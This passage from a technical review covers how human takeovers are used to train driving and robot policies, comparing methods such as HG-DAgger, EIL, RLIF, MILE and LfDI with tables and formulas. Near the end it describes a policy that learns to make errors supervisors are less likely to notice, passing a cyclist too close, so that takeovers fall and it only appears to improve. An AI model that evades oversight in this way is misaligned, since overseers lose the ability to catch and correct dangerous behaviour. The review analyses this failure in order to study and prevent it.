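Attention does not decline on the same schedule in everyone. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed three groups of drivers, each of which used a Volvo's steering and speed assistance for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, with little difference between the first half and the second. Keeping only the recordings from a driver's first weeks would therefore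 not have guaranteed that the driver was supervising the car attentively.

None of these studies measured whether the same person keeps taking over for the same error over several weeks. Measuring this would require staging identical errors at intervals, which is feasible in a simulator. Without that measurement, it is hard to say whether rising standards or fading attention affects takeovers more.

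### Inconsistent actions and weaker policies

Averaging works best when the data contain many actions for each situation. Robot datasets are often small, and a given situation may appear only a few times. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, studied what inconsistency does under these conditions. Their central quantity is action divergence, the difference between the actions the learned policy would take in a situation and those the demonstrator would take. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They prove that

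difference between the situations the policy visits and those the person visits ≤ (1/H) × sum over steps t of (H − t) × Dₜ

where H is the length of the run and Dₜ is the average action divergence at step t, in the situations the policy reaches. In a run of 100 steps, counted from zero, a divergence at the start has a weight of 1 and the same divergence at step 50 has a weight of 0.5. Early differences matter more because the policy has longer to drift away from familiar situations.

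When people's actions vary widely in similar situations, a policy trained on few examples struggles to learn the full range, and action divergence tends to rise. Belkhale and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the actions of a scripted demonstrator in two tasks. In the first, the demonstrator moved a point around an obstacle, and in the second, it used a robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. With large datasets (1,000 and 200 demonstrations), moderate noise did limited damage and sometimes helped, because the demonstrations covered more varied situations. With 10 and 50 demonstrations, the damage was much greater. A more expressive type of neural network, tested on the first task, had similar problems.

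They then grouped similar situations from existing recordings of people operating a simulated arm and calculated how much the actions differed within each group.

| Task and operators | Demonstrations | Variation in actions | Average length (steps) | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg, proficient | 200 | 0.073 | 150 | 58% |
| Nut onto peg, better | 100 | 0.062 | 190 | 36% |
| Nut onto peg, okay | 100 | 0.099 | 250 | 12% |
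| Nut onto peg, worse | 100 | 0.061 | 350 | 2% |
| Moving a can, proficient | 200 | 0.051 | 115 | 96% |
| Moving a can, better | 100 | 0.066 | 140 | 56% |
| Moving a can, okay | 100 | 0.079 | 180 | 40% |
| Moving a can, worse | 100 | 0.063 | 300 | 22% |

On both tasks, policies did worse when trained on the "okay" operators' actions, which varied more, than on the "better" operators' actions. But on the nut task, the "worse" operators' actions varied least of all, and the policy trained on them succeeded only 2% of the time, so a developer who kept the most consistent recordings by this measure would have kept the least useful ones. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that these operators grasped the nut in several different ways, which a measure based on single steps does not capture well.

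Average demonstration length predicted the order of success on both tasks. Longer demonstrations give a policy more steps at which to go wrong, but they may also come from less skilled operators. The proficient operators' advantage is partly due to their datasets being twice as large.

These were all demonstrations. Corrections that vary will probably be harder to learn from than demonstrations that vary, because corrections usually make up a smaller dataset and start from more unusual situations. If the log records who made each correction, a developer can check how much the supervisors' actions differ before pooling their data.

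## How these errors enter the learned policy

A bad correction affects a policy only through the training examples made from it. The same recording can produce very different examples, depending on which steps the developer keeps and what the training method assumes about them.

### Late takeovers

Suppose a car centred in a 3.5-metre lane on a straight road starts drifting right at 0.3 metres per second, and the driver takes over after 3 seconds. The car is then 0.9 metres off centre. If it is 1.8 metres wide, it had 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so its right wheels are already over the line. At 10 frames a second, the log contains 30 frames of uncorrected drift, followed by the recovery.

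If the developer clones the whole log, the policy learns from those 30 frames to let a drifting car keep drifting. If the recovery also takes 3 seconds, half of the new examples show the error. HG-DAgger avoids this by training only on the driver's steps. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) likewise keeps a robot's own steps only from runs that the robot completed without a takeover.

If the training data contains only the corrections, every recovery begins at least 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane. The retrained car may learn to come back from the lane line without learning to stay away from it, so it would drift, recover and drift again. Training on takeovers from a whole fleet does not help if all the drivers react late.

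The car passes through 0.6 and 0.3 metres on its way back, but by then it is heading towards the centre, and at some point the driver steers right to straighten up. Those frames pair a position slightly right of centre with steering to the right, whereas a car drifting right needs to steer left. At 20 metres per second, a car drifting out and one returning at the same sideways speed differ in heading by less than 2 degrees. A policy that can't distinguish them from a camera image could learn to steer a drifting car further from the centre.

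Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how delaying takeovers affects learning by using HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid robot. The supervisor was an oracle, a program with access to an expert policy. It summed the squared differences between the robot's actions and the expert's over a window of recent steps, and the expert took over when the sum passed a threshold. A higher threshold meant later takeovers. Late takeovers did worse even though the three datasets were the same size, so the difference was not simply due to having less data.

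| Delay | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

The ranges show one standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues do not state the unit for terminations, but the number tripled from low to high delay, and reward fell by 20%. An expert policy supplied the corrective actions in all three cases, so clumsy corrections cannot explain the difference.

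The oracle, however, tolerated small errors and could react at once to a very large one, while a distracted driver may react late to both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that delay does harm than of how much harm to expect on a road. In the same study, some people supervising simulated cars did not react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

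Late corrections can teach a policy to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong, even in runs that succeed. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, collected two kinds of corrections for a real robot arm. In one, the operator watched the robot and stepped in when an error occurred or looked likely. In the other, a headset displayed the robot's planned movements, so the operator could step in earlier. The researchers then trained policies with HG-DAgger and counted unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away and trying again, in 120 successful runs for each kind. They found 214 with the later corrections and 21 with the earlier ones.

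Handing control back late can extend a correction into situations that the policy already handles, as *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) points out. If the driver in the example recovers in 3 seconds but keeps control for another 12, only 30 of the 150 frames in the correction show the recovery. The rest show ordinary lane keeping, so training that samples frames at random will mostly pick those.

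### Clumsy corrections

A cloned policy is trained to reproduce the corrector's behaviour, including wasted movements. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that copying is competitive when the corrector is perfect but becomes less so as the corrections get worse. Their simulated correctors had four levels of skill, with average success rates of 48%, 71%, 81% and 100% on three robot tasks. People's success rate of about 70% to 80% is closest to the two middle levels.

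Even successful corrections can teach unwanted habits. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) restarted a simulated robot at moments when its policy had begun to fail, and one operator completed each task from there. They trained the policy on 2,320 successful recoveries, then tested it from failures it had not seen in training and from normal starting positions. In the last column of the table, each attempt is limited to 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration.

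| Additional training | Recovery from failures | Success from normal starts | Success from normal starts, strict time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% | 33.6% |
| Demonstrations only | 22.5% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Corrections only | 51.9% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 45.3% | 27.5% | 2.7% |

Copying the corrections more than doubled the recovery rate but cut success from normal starts by about two thirds. Li and colleagues attribute part of the loss to slowness. The operator's controller produced slower commands, and the policy copied them even when nothing had gone wrong. Of its 61 successes from normal starts, 59 took longer than the strict time limit. Adding demonstrations restored some of the lost success but very little of the speed.

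The study used one operator and trained each policy once, so another operator might produce a smaller loss. The program also chose when each takeover began, so the study did not test human timing. The results still show that a developer who tests only whether the policy recovers from failures could miss a large decline in its ordinary performance.

### Opposite corrections

Averaging can steer a car into an obstacle even when most supervisors pass it on the same side. Suppose an obstacle 1.8 metres wide stands directly ahead of a car of the same width. The car has to move more than 1.8 metres sideways to clear it. Some supervisors move 2 metres to the left and the others 2 metres to the right. If p is the share who go left, a policy that minimises squared error learns

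shift to the left = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 metres

If 70% of supervisors steer 2 metres left around an obstacle and 30% steer 2 metres right, a policy trained to minimise mean squared error moves the car only 0.8 metres left and hits the obstacle. The average clears the obstacle only when more than 95% of supervisors choose the same side. This problem can't be seen in the training error, because with an even split, driving straight into the obstacle has a mean squared error of 4, while either safe manoeuvre has an error of 8.

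The same averaging effect can leave a machine standing still. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated agent rewarded for reaching any of several goals. When it had opposite goals to choose from, the agent barely moved if its policy was limited to a single cluster of actions. The agent learned by trial and error, so averaging can also be a problem for policies that don't copy people.

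A single supervisor can also create a conflict by steering right when earlier demonstrations taught the policy to pass on the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues warn that copying such corrections can add unwanted strategies to the policy.

Some policies can represent several choices without averaging them. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Different starting numbers can produce different movements, so the car can go 2 metres left on one run and 2 metres right on another. *Physical AI* also lists methods that first choose among groups of similar actions and then adjust the details.

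A policy with this ability may still not learn both choices. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped object by 180 degrees, which is equally easy clockwise and anticlockwise. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each batch of training data. Even so, across the ten policies they trained, an average of 97.6% of a policy's attempts went in one direction, and that direction varied between training runs.

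The proposed explanation is that averaging returns during training. A diffusion policy learns to remove noise that the training algorithm has added to recorded movements. When the noise is heavy, clockwise and anticlockwise movements look alike, and the best prediction is close to their average. As the noise decreases, the network has to separate the two directions again. If it does this poorly, small chance differences in training can make it favour one. A calculation based directly on the demonstrations preserved both directions, so the problem seems to lie in what the network learned. Pairing the noise with the movements more systematically during training restored much of the missing variety.

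The data also contribute. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) notes that a log contains only the action the person took at each decision point, not the alternatives. Learning only one side is much safer for the car than learning the average, but it becomes a problem when traffic blocks that side.

A policy that learns both choices also has to stick to one. If it starts to the left and half a second later samples a movement to the right, it can still end up in the middle. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could express conflicting left and right decisions, but could also be inconsistent in complex city traffic. *Physical AI* recommends judging such policies by how often each strategy succeeds and how consistently the policy follows it. A policy can also learn several choices without learning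 which are good. If 30% of the corrections for a situation are clumsy, a policy that reproduces the full range will be clumsy about 30% of the time in that situation.

Averaging may be less common in practice than the example suggests. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that standard robot simulation benchmarks contain few situations with several distinct valid actions, and that simple regression remained competitive on those benchmarks. Corrections pooled from many drivers could well contain more conflicts than the benchmarks do, so it makes sense to check for conflicts before choosing a more complex policy.

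### Needless caution and approved errors

Unneeded takeovers can have a large effect because HG-DAgger records data only while the driver is in control. Suppose a car merges safely at a junction 95 times, and on another five occasions a nervous driver takes over and brakes. HG-DAgger adds the five braking episodes to the training data and leaves out the 95 merges. All the new data for that junction then show braking, and the policy may learn to hesitate where it had been driving well. Adding complete runs without a takeover, as Hu and colleagues do, restores some of the balance.

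The policy will not always become more cautious. Copying the Porsche commuters, who often intervened to exceed the legal limit, would teach speeding.

Other methods learn from the timing of takeovers and penalise the policy for the steps that led up to them. These methods therefore penalise acceptable driving when a human takes over unnecessarily, and Zhu and colleagues note that penalties set too high make a policy overly conservative. A late takeover makes it hard to know which steps to penalise. When Zhu and colleagues labelled all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, the policy performed poorly, probably because many of those steps were harmless.

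Missed and late takeovers cause the opposite error if the method treats the absence of a takeover as approval. In the drift example, a rule that labels only the last second before the takeover as bad would label the first 20 of the 30 frames of drift as good.

Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), with human supervisors in simulated traffic. On a four-lane highway, every EIL run ended early in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% of HG-DAgger runs. The EIL policy drove faster but covered about a quarter of the distance. The researchers blame the assumption that a state is good unless it leads to a takeover, which made dangerous driving look safe. But EIL had fewer early terminations than HG-DAgger at a roundabout (30% against 36%) and about as many at an intersection, so treating the absence of a takeover as approval does not always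 produce worse results than ignoring it.

Rewarding corrections can also give credit to the mistakes that caused them. Q-OIL guides exploration by giving the robot a small bonus for each step under human control. Because values include later rewards, the bonus can raise the value of the steps before the takeover. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step correction adds about 1.8 to the value at its start, more than a reward of 1 for completing the task. Ten steps earlier, when the robot is already going wrong, it still adds about 1.6. The policy can then learn to get into trouble. Q-OIL includes a safeguard against this. When Teegavarapu and colleagues removed it in a simple navigation task, the agent got stuck and did not make progress towards the goal.

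### How a better policy changes its own data

These errors change from one round of training to the next, because the policy influences when people take over. Suppose the car drifts 100 times in the first round, and the driver takes over each time at 0.9 metres off centre. After retraining, it drifts only 20 times, but the driver now trusts it more and waits 4 seconds, until it is 1.2 metres off centre. The second round therefore adds fewer corrections, and they all begin further out. Neither round includes an example of what to do when the car has drifted only 0.3 metres, so the policy may get better at emergency recoveries but keep the fault that makes the car drift.

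Zhu and colleagues built this pattern into their data collection by raising the takeover threshold as the policy improved. They assumed that supervisors are more willing to trust a better policy to recover from small mistakes, but they did not measure this. The opposite is also possible, since people corrected the more competent robot arm earlier. Whether takeovers come later probably depends on the task and on how closely people watch.

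Takeovers should become rarer as the policy improves, because people have fewer reasons to intervene. Q-OIL makes use of this by applying its bonus only to steps under human control, so the bonus has less influence as takeovers decline. HG-DAgger has no such mechanism. Its dataset keeps corrections of errors that the policy no longer makes, while examples of the remaining errors arrive more slowly. A developer can give the newest corrections more weight, but this also amplifies any flaws in them.

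A takeover also affects the rest of the run. If a person rescues a robot halfway through a task, the robot starts the second half from a position it might never have reached alone. Hu and colleagues therefore end each run once the correction is over. In a simulated assembly task, their policies improved faster with this rule than when the robot carried on. The rule would be hard to apply to a car in traffic, which has to keep driving, but a developer could leave out the part of the log after the takeover.

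Delay and changing data can make each other worse. *Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning from Human Intervention with Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Ling, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats both as obstacles to copying a driver faithfully. Its method adapts to the changing data during training. In two driving simulators, the method was safer and completed more tasks than earlier methods, with less human intervention data.

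### When imperfect data help

Some imperfect data can be worth keeping, because a policy trained only on perfect driving has no examples of recovery to learn from. Disturbances during data collection can provide them. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes research on this approach, including DART, a 2017 method that adds noise to an expert's actions. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the expert then shows how to bring it back.

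*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that, if the expert can recover from small disturbances, adding noise while the expert acts can prevent errors from growing exponentially with the length of the run. The noise provides examples close to the expert's path, in the directions where the policy's errors would otherwise grow. The expert does not have to watch or correct the policy. In tests on a simulated humanoid, this method worked more reliably than DAgger.

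Hu and colleagues show that deliberately inefficient corrections can help too. Their operators first moved the robot back to a familiar position, even if that undid some progress, and then completed the current step. The robot learned to back up and try again. It hung a shirt in 78.3% of attempts with 5 hours of data, while an earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the robots and setups differed, but this approach also beat HG-DAgger in the researchers' own tests.

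Zhu and colleagues found in their delay experiment that late takeovers made the policy less robust, though they considered the possibility that such imperfect data could help. The drift example suggests why. With small random disturbances, the data would include corrections at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, before a large error develops. A consistently late driver supplies examples only from 0.9 metres outwards. In a dataset of fixed size, the delay therefore leaves fewer examples of the situations in which errors begin.

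The delay experiment never combined early and late corrections, so it does not show whether late ones are useful when early ones are also available. Jiang and colleagues combined them with their robot arm. The table gives the success rates of policies they trained with HG-DAgger on five episodes of corrections. The mixture contained two early episodes and three late ones.

| Task | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixture |
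|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% |

The mixture of early and late corrections did best on all four tasks, but only the lemon task shows a large advantage. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, so a difference of 4 percentage points is a single attempt. The results still fit the idea that early corrections teach a policy to avoid errors and late ones teach it to recover. However, the same mixture did worse than either kind alone with a training method that compares each correction with the robot's rejected plan. Developers would therefore need to test any mixture with the training method they plan to use.

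## Learning from the decision to take over

A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is a poor example of how to brake, but the takeover still shows that something went wrong in the seconds before it. HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the braking and discards those seconds. Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If so, a policy may learn more from when supervisors act than from what they do. Methods built on this idea depend less on how well supervisors correct mistakes and more on how well they decide when to take over.

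### Good-enough steps and bad steps

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). EIL counts the absence of a takeover as approval and assumes that supervisors take over as soon as the system stops driving well enough. Their longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), added a test with an inconsistent supervisor.

The policy gives each available action a cost score, Q, and takes the action with the lowest score. Training adjusts the scores to meet a different requirement for each part of the log, where B is the highest acceptable score:

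| Part of the log | Requirement | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in control, no takeover soon afterwards | Q is at most B | max(0, Q − B) |
| Pre-takeover window | Q is above B | max(0, B − Q) |
| Supervisor in control | The person's action scores lower than any other | Sum over other actions of max(0, Q of the person's action − Q of the other action) |

The loss is the sum of the first two penalties plus λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues used B = 0 and λ = 1. They describe the requirements as constraints on a value function, but Q only has to fall on the correct side of B and rank the person's action first. It does not have to predict future reward as an ordinary critic does. With a very large λ, EIL becomes HG-DAgger. Without the third penalty, the supervisor only needs a stop button.

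A small example from the 2021 paper shows what the first two penalties add. A policy makes two choices in a row. If it goes left at the first, it gets into trouble, and the supervisor takes over and demonstrates a recovery. HG-DAgger trains only on the recovery, so a policy that always goes left and then copies the recovery perfectly has a loss of zero. EIL also penalises going left, because it led to the takeover.

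Spencer and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one learned policy has nearly as low a loss as the best single policy could have achieved on all the data. The proof requires a simple score, such as a weighted sum of features. The guarantee covers agreement with the labels, so a policy can meet it while repeating an error that supervisors overlooked.

### Driving tests with a model car

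The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the car chose one of 64 short planned paths using a weighted sum of features such as the path's curvature and its distance from the nearest obstacle. The researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. In simulation, EIL learned from fewer steps than DAgger, HG-DAgger and behaviour cloning. The table shows results for the physical car in a sharp right turn, with a human supervisor.

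| Method | Steps of human control before collisions stopped | Total steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness of steering at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved in 1,680 | Not achieved in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions in half as many steps as EIL, but its final policy weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. Spencer and colleagues attribute this rougher driving to HG-DAgger learning mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL also counted smooth, uninterrupted stretches as good. In this test, using the timing of takeovers improved how the car drove more than how fast it learned. The supervisor was told to intervene as consistently as possible, which favours EIL.

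In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the supervisor took over, and both extremes slowed learning. A supervisor who stepped in at the slightest fault kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from. A very passive supervisor gave the car no warnings or examples.

Spencer and colleagues then tested an inconsistent supervisor in a racing game that the policy played from images. The supervisor was a neural network that decided when to take over and how to steer, and it often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL's data therefore labelled some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a human novice might have a similar effect. However, HG-DAgger does not use the timing labels, so wrong labels cannot be the only reason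 both methods stopped improving. The network's corrections may also have been poor, and the test did not vary the quality of the labels and the corrections separately.

### A penalty at each takeover

EIL requires the developer to decide how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method, avoids this choice by using reinforcement learning. The step that leads directly to a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other step, including those under human control, receives 0. The algorithm trains the policy to incur as few penalties as possible.

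The value function carries the penalty backwards, so a takeover many steps ahead still lowers the value of the present situation. If another action would have prevented the takeover, that action has a higher value and the policy can learn to prefer it. If the takeover was already inevitable, all the actions have about the same low value. In principle, this identifies the decision that led to the takeover, but the algorithm needs enough experience of the alternatives to compare them. The corrections supply some of that experience, and the policy does not have to copy them.

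For the theory, Luo and colleagues assume a gate with two levels:

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, supervisor's action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here Q is the value function the supervisor uses to judge the robot, and δ is how much worse the robot's action may be before the supervisor objects. In the experiments β is about 0.95, so the supervisor usually takes over when the robot's action is clearly worse and occasionally does so for no reason. The supervisor can judge the robot by a better policy than the one they can carry out, just as a passenger who drives badly may still recognise bad driving.

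Let V be the expected total reward of a policy. Luo and colleagues prove that

V(best) − V(RLIF) ≤ the smaller of [V(best) − V(judge)] and [V(best) − V(supervisor)], plus δε / (1 − γ)

V(judge) is the reward of a policy that acts as well as the supervisor judges, and V(supervisor) is the reward of the supervisor's own actions. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from either one, and γ is the discount factor. For DAgger, the same analysis gives a limit of V(best) − V(supervisor) plus the same last term. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the supervisor would earn 60, and a policy that acts as well as the supervisor judges would earn 90. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5, so RLIF can fall short of the best policy by at most 15 and DAgger by at most 45. These are upper limits, so they do not guarantee that RLIF outperforms DAgger on every task.

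The result depends on several assumptions about the gate. β must exceed 0.5, so that bad actions lead to takeovers more often than good ones. The supervisor must accept a robot that acts as the supervisor would. Takeovers must also be equally likely after every acceptable action, so that they penalise all good policies alike. Drivers who take over to leave the highway break this last assumption, because they do it in predictable places. A policy penalised for those takeovers could learn to keep out of the exit lane.

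### Good judgement and good corrections

Luo and colleagues varied the supervisor's judgement and skill separately on a simulated walking robot. A score of 100 equals a reference expert's score, and the percentages give the level of the policies that supplied the judgement and the corrections.

| Corrections | Poor judgement (10%) | Middling judgement (60%) | Good judgement (110%) |
|---|---|---|---|
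| Strong (about 110%) | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| Weak (about 20%) | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

RLIF works with clumsy supervisors mainly if they know when to step in. In simulation, a supervisor that could barely walk but judged well when to take over produced a better policy than one that walked expertly but judged badly, although results for the latter varied greatly between runs. The quality of the corrections hardly mattered when the supervisor's judgement was good, but weak corrections more than halved the score when it was poor.

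With an experienced human operator, RLIF taught a real robot arm to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. On a cloth-unfolding task, it reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Those attempts lasted at most five seconds each, so there was little uncertainty about which action caused a takeover. RLIF does not always learn this quickly, and it failed with the human supervisors in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

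*Res-HIL* (2026), a newer method for robot hands, spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover and makes it smaller for earlier steps, since those are less certain to have caused the problem. It penalises only the first few takeovers in a run and also rewards the robot for completing the task, so the robot cannot get the highest reward just by avoiding takeovers.

### A probability for the choice

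In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) directly model the supervisor's decision to take over. They point out that a person watching a robot has to decide before seeing its next action, based on what they expect the robot to do and how serious a mistake would be. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

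Their model uses a probit, a standard way of turning the advantage of one option over another into a probability of choosing it:

P(takeover in s) = Σₐ h(a) × Φ( Σᵦ m(b) × [ln h(a) − ln h(b)] − c )

- h(a) is the probability that the supervisor would choose action a in situation s if they were in control.
- m(b) is the probability the supervisor gives to the robot choosing action b. This is their mental model of the robot.
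- ln h(a) − ln h(b) is how much better a seems to the supervisor than b. The difference in log probabilities equals the difference in value because Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value.
- c is the effort of taking over.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 0.5 when the expected advantage just equals the effort, and approaches 1 as the advantage grows.

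Suppose a supervisor would brake with probability 0.9 and carry on with probability 0.1, so braking seems better by ln 9, or about 2.2. With c = 1, the probability of a takeover is about 81% if the supervisor is sure the robot will carry on, and about 14% if they are sure it will brake.

Two neural networks learn h and m from the log. The loss gives equal weight to the model's error in predicting whether a takeover happens at each step and h's error in predicting the actions in the correction. After training, the robot uses h as its policy. A step without a takeover suggests only that the supervisor's preferred action was not enough of an improvement to be worth the effort, not that the robot should copy what it did there. This reading is weaker and more plausible than EIL's, but half of the loss still trains h to copy the corrections, so clumsy ones can still do harm.

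### How well the model fits people

In four simulated tasks, MILE did best or tied for best after 15 episodes of data. On two of them, Korkmaz and Bıyık then continued in rounds of one episode each. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the policy that had supplied the corrections, and it later surpassed that policy. However, the simulated supervisors took over according to MILE's own formula, which gave it an advantage over methods that make other assumptions.

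The tests with people avoid this problem. A real robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. With a human supervisor, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger and two methods that clone weighted data improved little. In a separate study, ten people supervised the same task and were in control about 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a model that always predicted no takeover, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Most participants rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

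Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that supervisors have a realistic idea of what the robot will do. The participants watched three runs of the initial policy before they began, which helped them form one. A driver who expects a competent car to fail may take over often, and MILE could in theory account for this through m rather than by treating the car's policy as bad. But the log does not record what the driver expected, so it may be hard to distinguish a wrong expectation from a bad policy during training.

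The model also assumes that people decide based on the present situation alone, although they respond to progress lost over several steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it does not capture people who wait to see whether a robot will recover. It also leaves out inattention. If a driver looks away for three seconds and doesn't take over, the only explanations available in the model are that the driver was content with the car or found a takeover too much trouble. The effort c cannot correct for this, because it is a fixed number chosen by the developer. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it anywhere from 3 to 150 depending on the task, to suit the scale of each policy's log probabilities.

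### Using labels for how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) for supervisors who react late. As in their humanoid experiment, every action has a cost and the supervisor takes over when

the summed cost of the last w steps > α

where α is the supervisor's tolerance at the time. If a drifting car adds 0.1 to the cost at every frame, a supervisor with a tolerance of 1 takes over just after the tenth frame, and one with a tolerance of 3 just after the thirtieth. The supervisor does not know the costs, but can say afterwards roughly how late the takeover was:

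1. The system had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It had made a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state and would have crashed or left the road without immediate action.
4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor could no longer prevent it.

LfDI uses these labels as values of α. The labels describe how bad the situation had become, which depends only partly on delay. If another car suddenly cuts in, a takeover could be labeled 3 even when the driver reacts instantly.

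The labels allow the method to compare segments of driving. A segment that ended in a takeover at level 3 must have cost more than 3. One that a supervisor with a tolerance of 2 left alone must have cost less than 2, so the first was worse. But a takeover at level 1 and an uninterrupted segment at level 3 allow no conclusion, since either could have cost more. LfDI trains a neural network to estimate the cost of each step, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise comparisons:

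P(segment i is worse than segment j) = e^Cᵢ / (e^Cᵢ + e^Cⱼ)

Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the summed costs of the two segments. With sums of 5 and 3, the probability that the first segment is worse is 88%. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the segment labelled worse. If one kind of step appears both before takeovers and in uninterrupted driving, giving it a high cost would make some of these comparisons wrong. The network therefore tends to assign the cost to steps that appear mainly before takeovers, instead of penalising every step in the window equally.

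Comparisons alone leave the costs poorly determined. Adding the same amount to every step changes both sums equally and leaves every probability as it was. Zhu and colleagues therefore take actions from human driving, add random noise ε and include a second loss:

(estimated cost of the noisy action − size of ε)²

LfDI sets the cost of the person's own action to zero and gives actions a higher cost the further they are from it. It then trains the policy to keep its estimated cost low everywhere and to copy the person wherever the person was in control. LfDI thus allows for late takeovers but still treats the corrections as optimal.

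### The driving results

Human supervisors tested LfDI in three simple traffic simulations. The table shows the share of runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| People compare pairs of segments directly | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
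| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On the highway, LfDI also travelled about 80% farther than HG-DAgger, at a slightly lower speed. Its advantage was much smaller at the intersection, where the two completed about the same share of runs. Other simulated cars there often crashed into each other and blocked the way, which limited how well any policy could do. The highway also had the most data, with more than 2,200 takeovers.

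Zhu and colleagues then changed parts of the method on the highway:

| Version of LfDI | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.34 |
| Average of five cost networks | 0.28 |
| No added runs without a supervisor | 0.50 |
| Noisy delay labels | 0.58 |
| No loss on noisy human actions | 0.99 |

LfDI did better than HG-DAgger even with noisy delay labels. The researchers gave supervisors a target delay for each run. Supervisors treated it as guidance and afterwards reported how late they had actually been. The noisy labels were the target delays rather than the reported ones. Because supervisors were told how long to delay, the data are a poor guide to how often they react late on their own. The instructions also reminded supervisors to think about delay, which may have made their reports more accurate than an ordinary driver's would be.

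### Errors that nobody notices

A policy can avoid takeovers by making fewer errors, or by making errors that supervisors are less likely to notice. Suppose a car passing a cyclist can either swerve late, which the driver catches 90% of the time, or pass too close, which the driver catches 10% of the time. With a penalty of 1 per takeover, the expected penalties are 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy has not yet discovered a safe way to pass, training favours passing too close, however dangerous that is. Takeovers fall, so the car appears to improve. More data from the same driver only reinforces this preference.

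Errors that supervisors miss at random do less damage. If supervisors miss half of all errors, regardless of type, every expected penalty is halved but the ranking of the actions stays the same, so the policy learns the same behavior more slowly.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested both situations on a simulated spacecraft landing. Their supervisor was a program that could only stop the run. They compared RLIF with their own method, RIFT, which also penalises the policy for moving away from an earlier policy cloned from demonstrations. The table shows how often each method landed the spacecraft successfully.

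| Gate | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62–66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps at which it should act | 31% | 99% |
| Stops 80% of runs without a reason | 47% | 92% |
| Acts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
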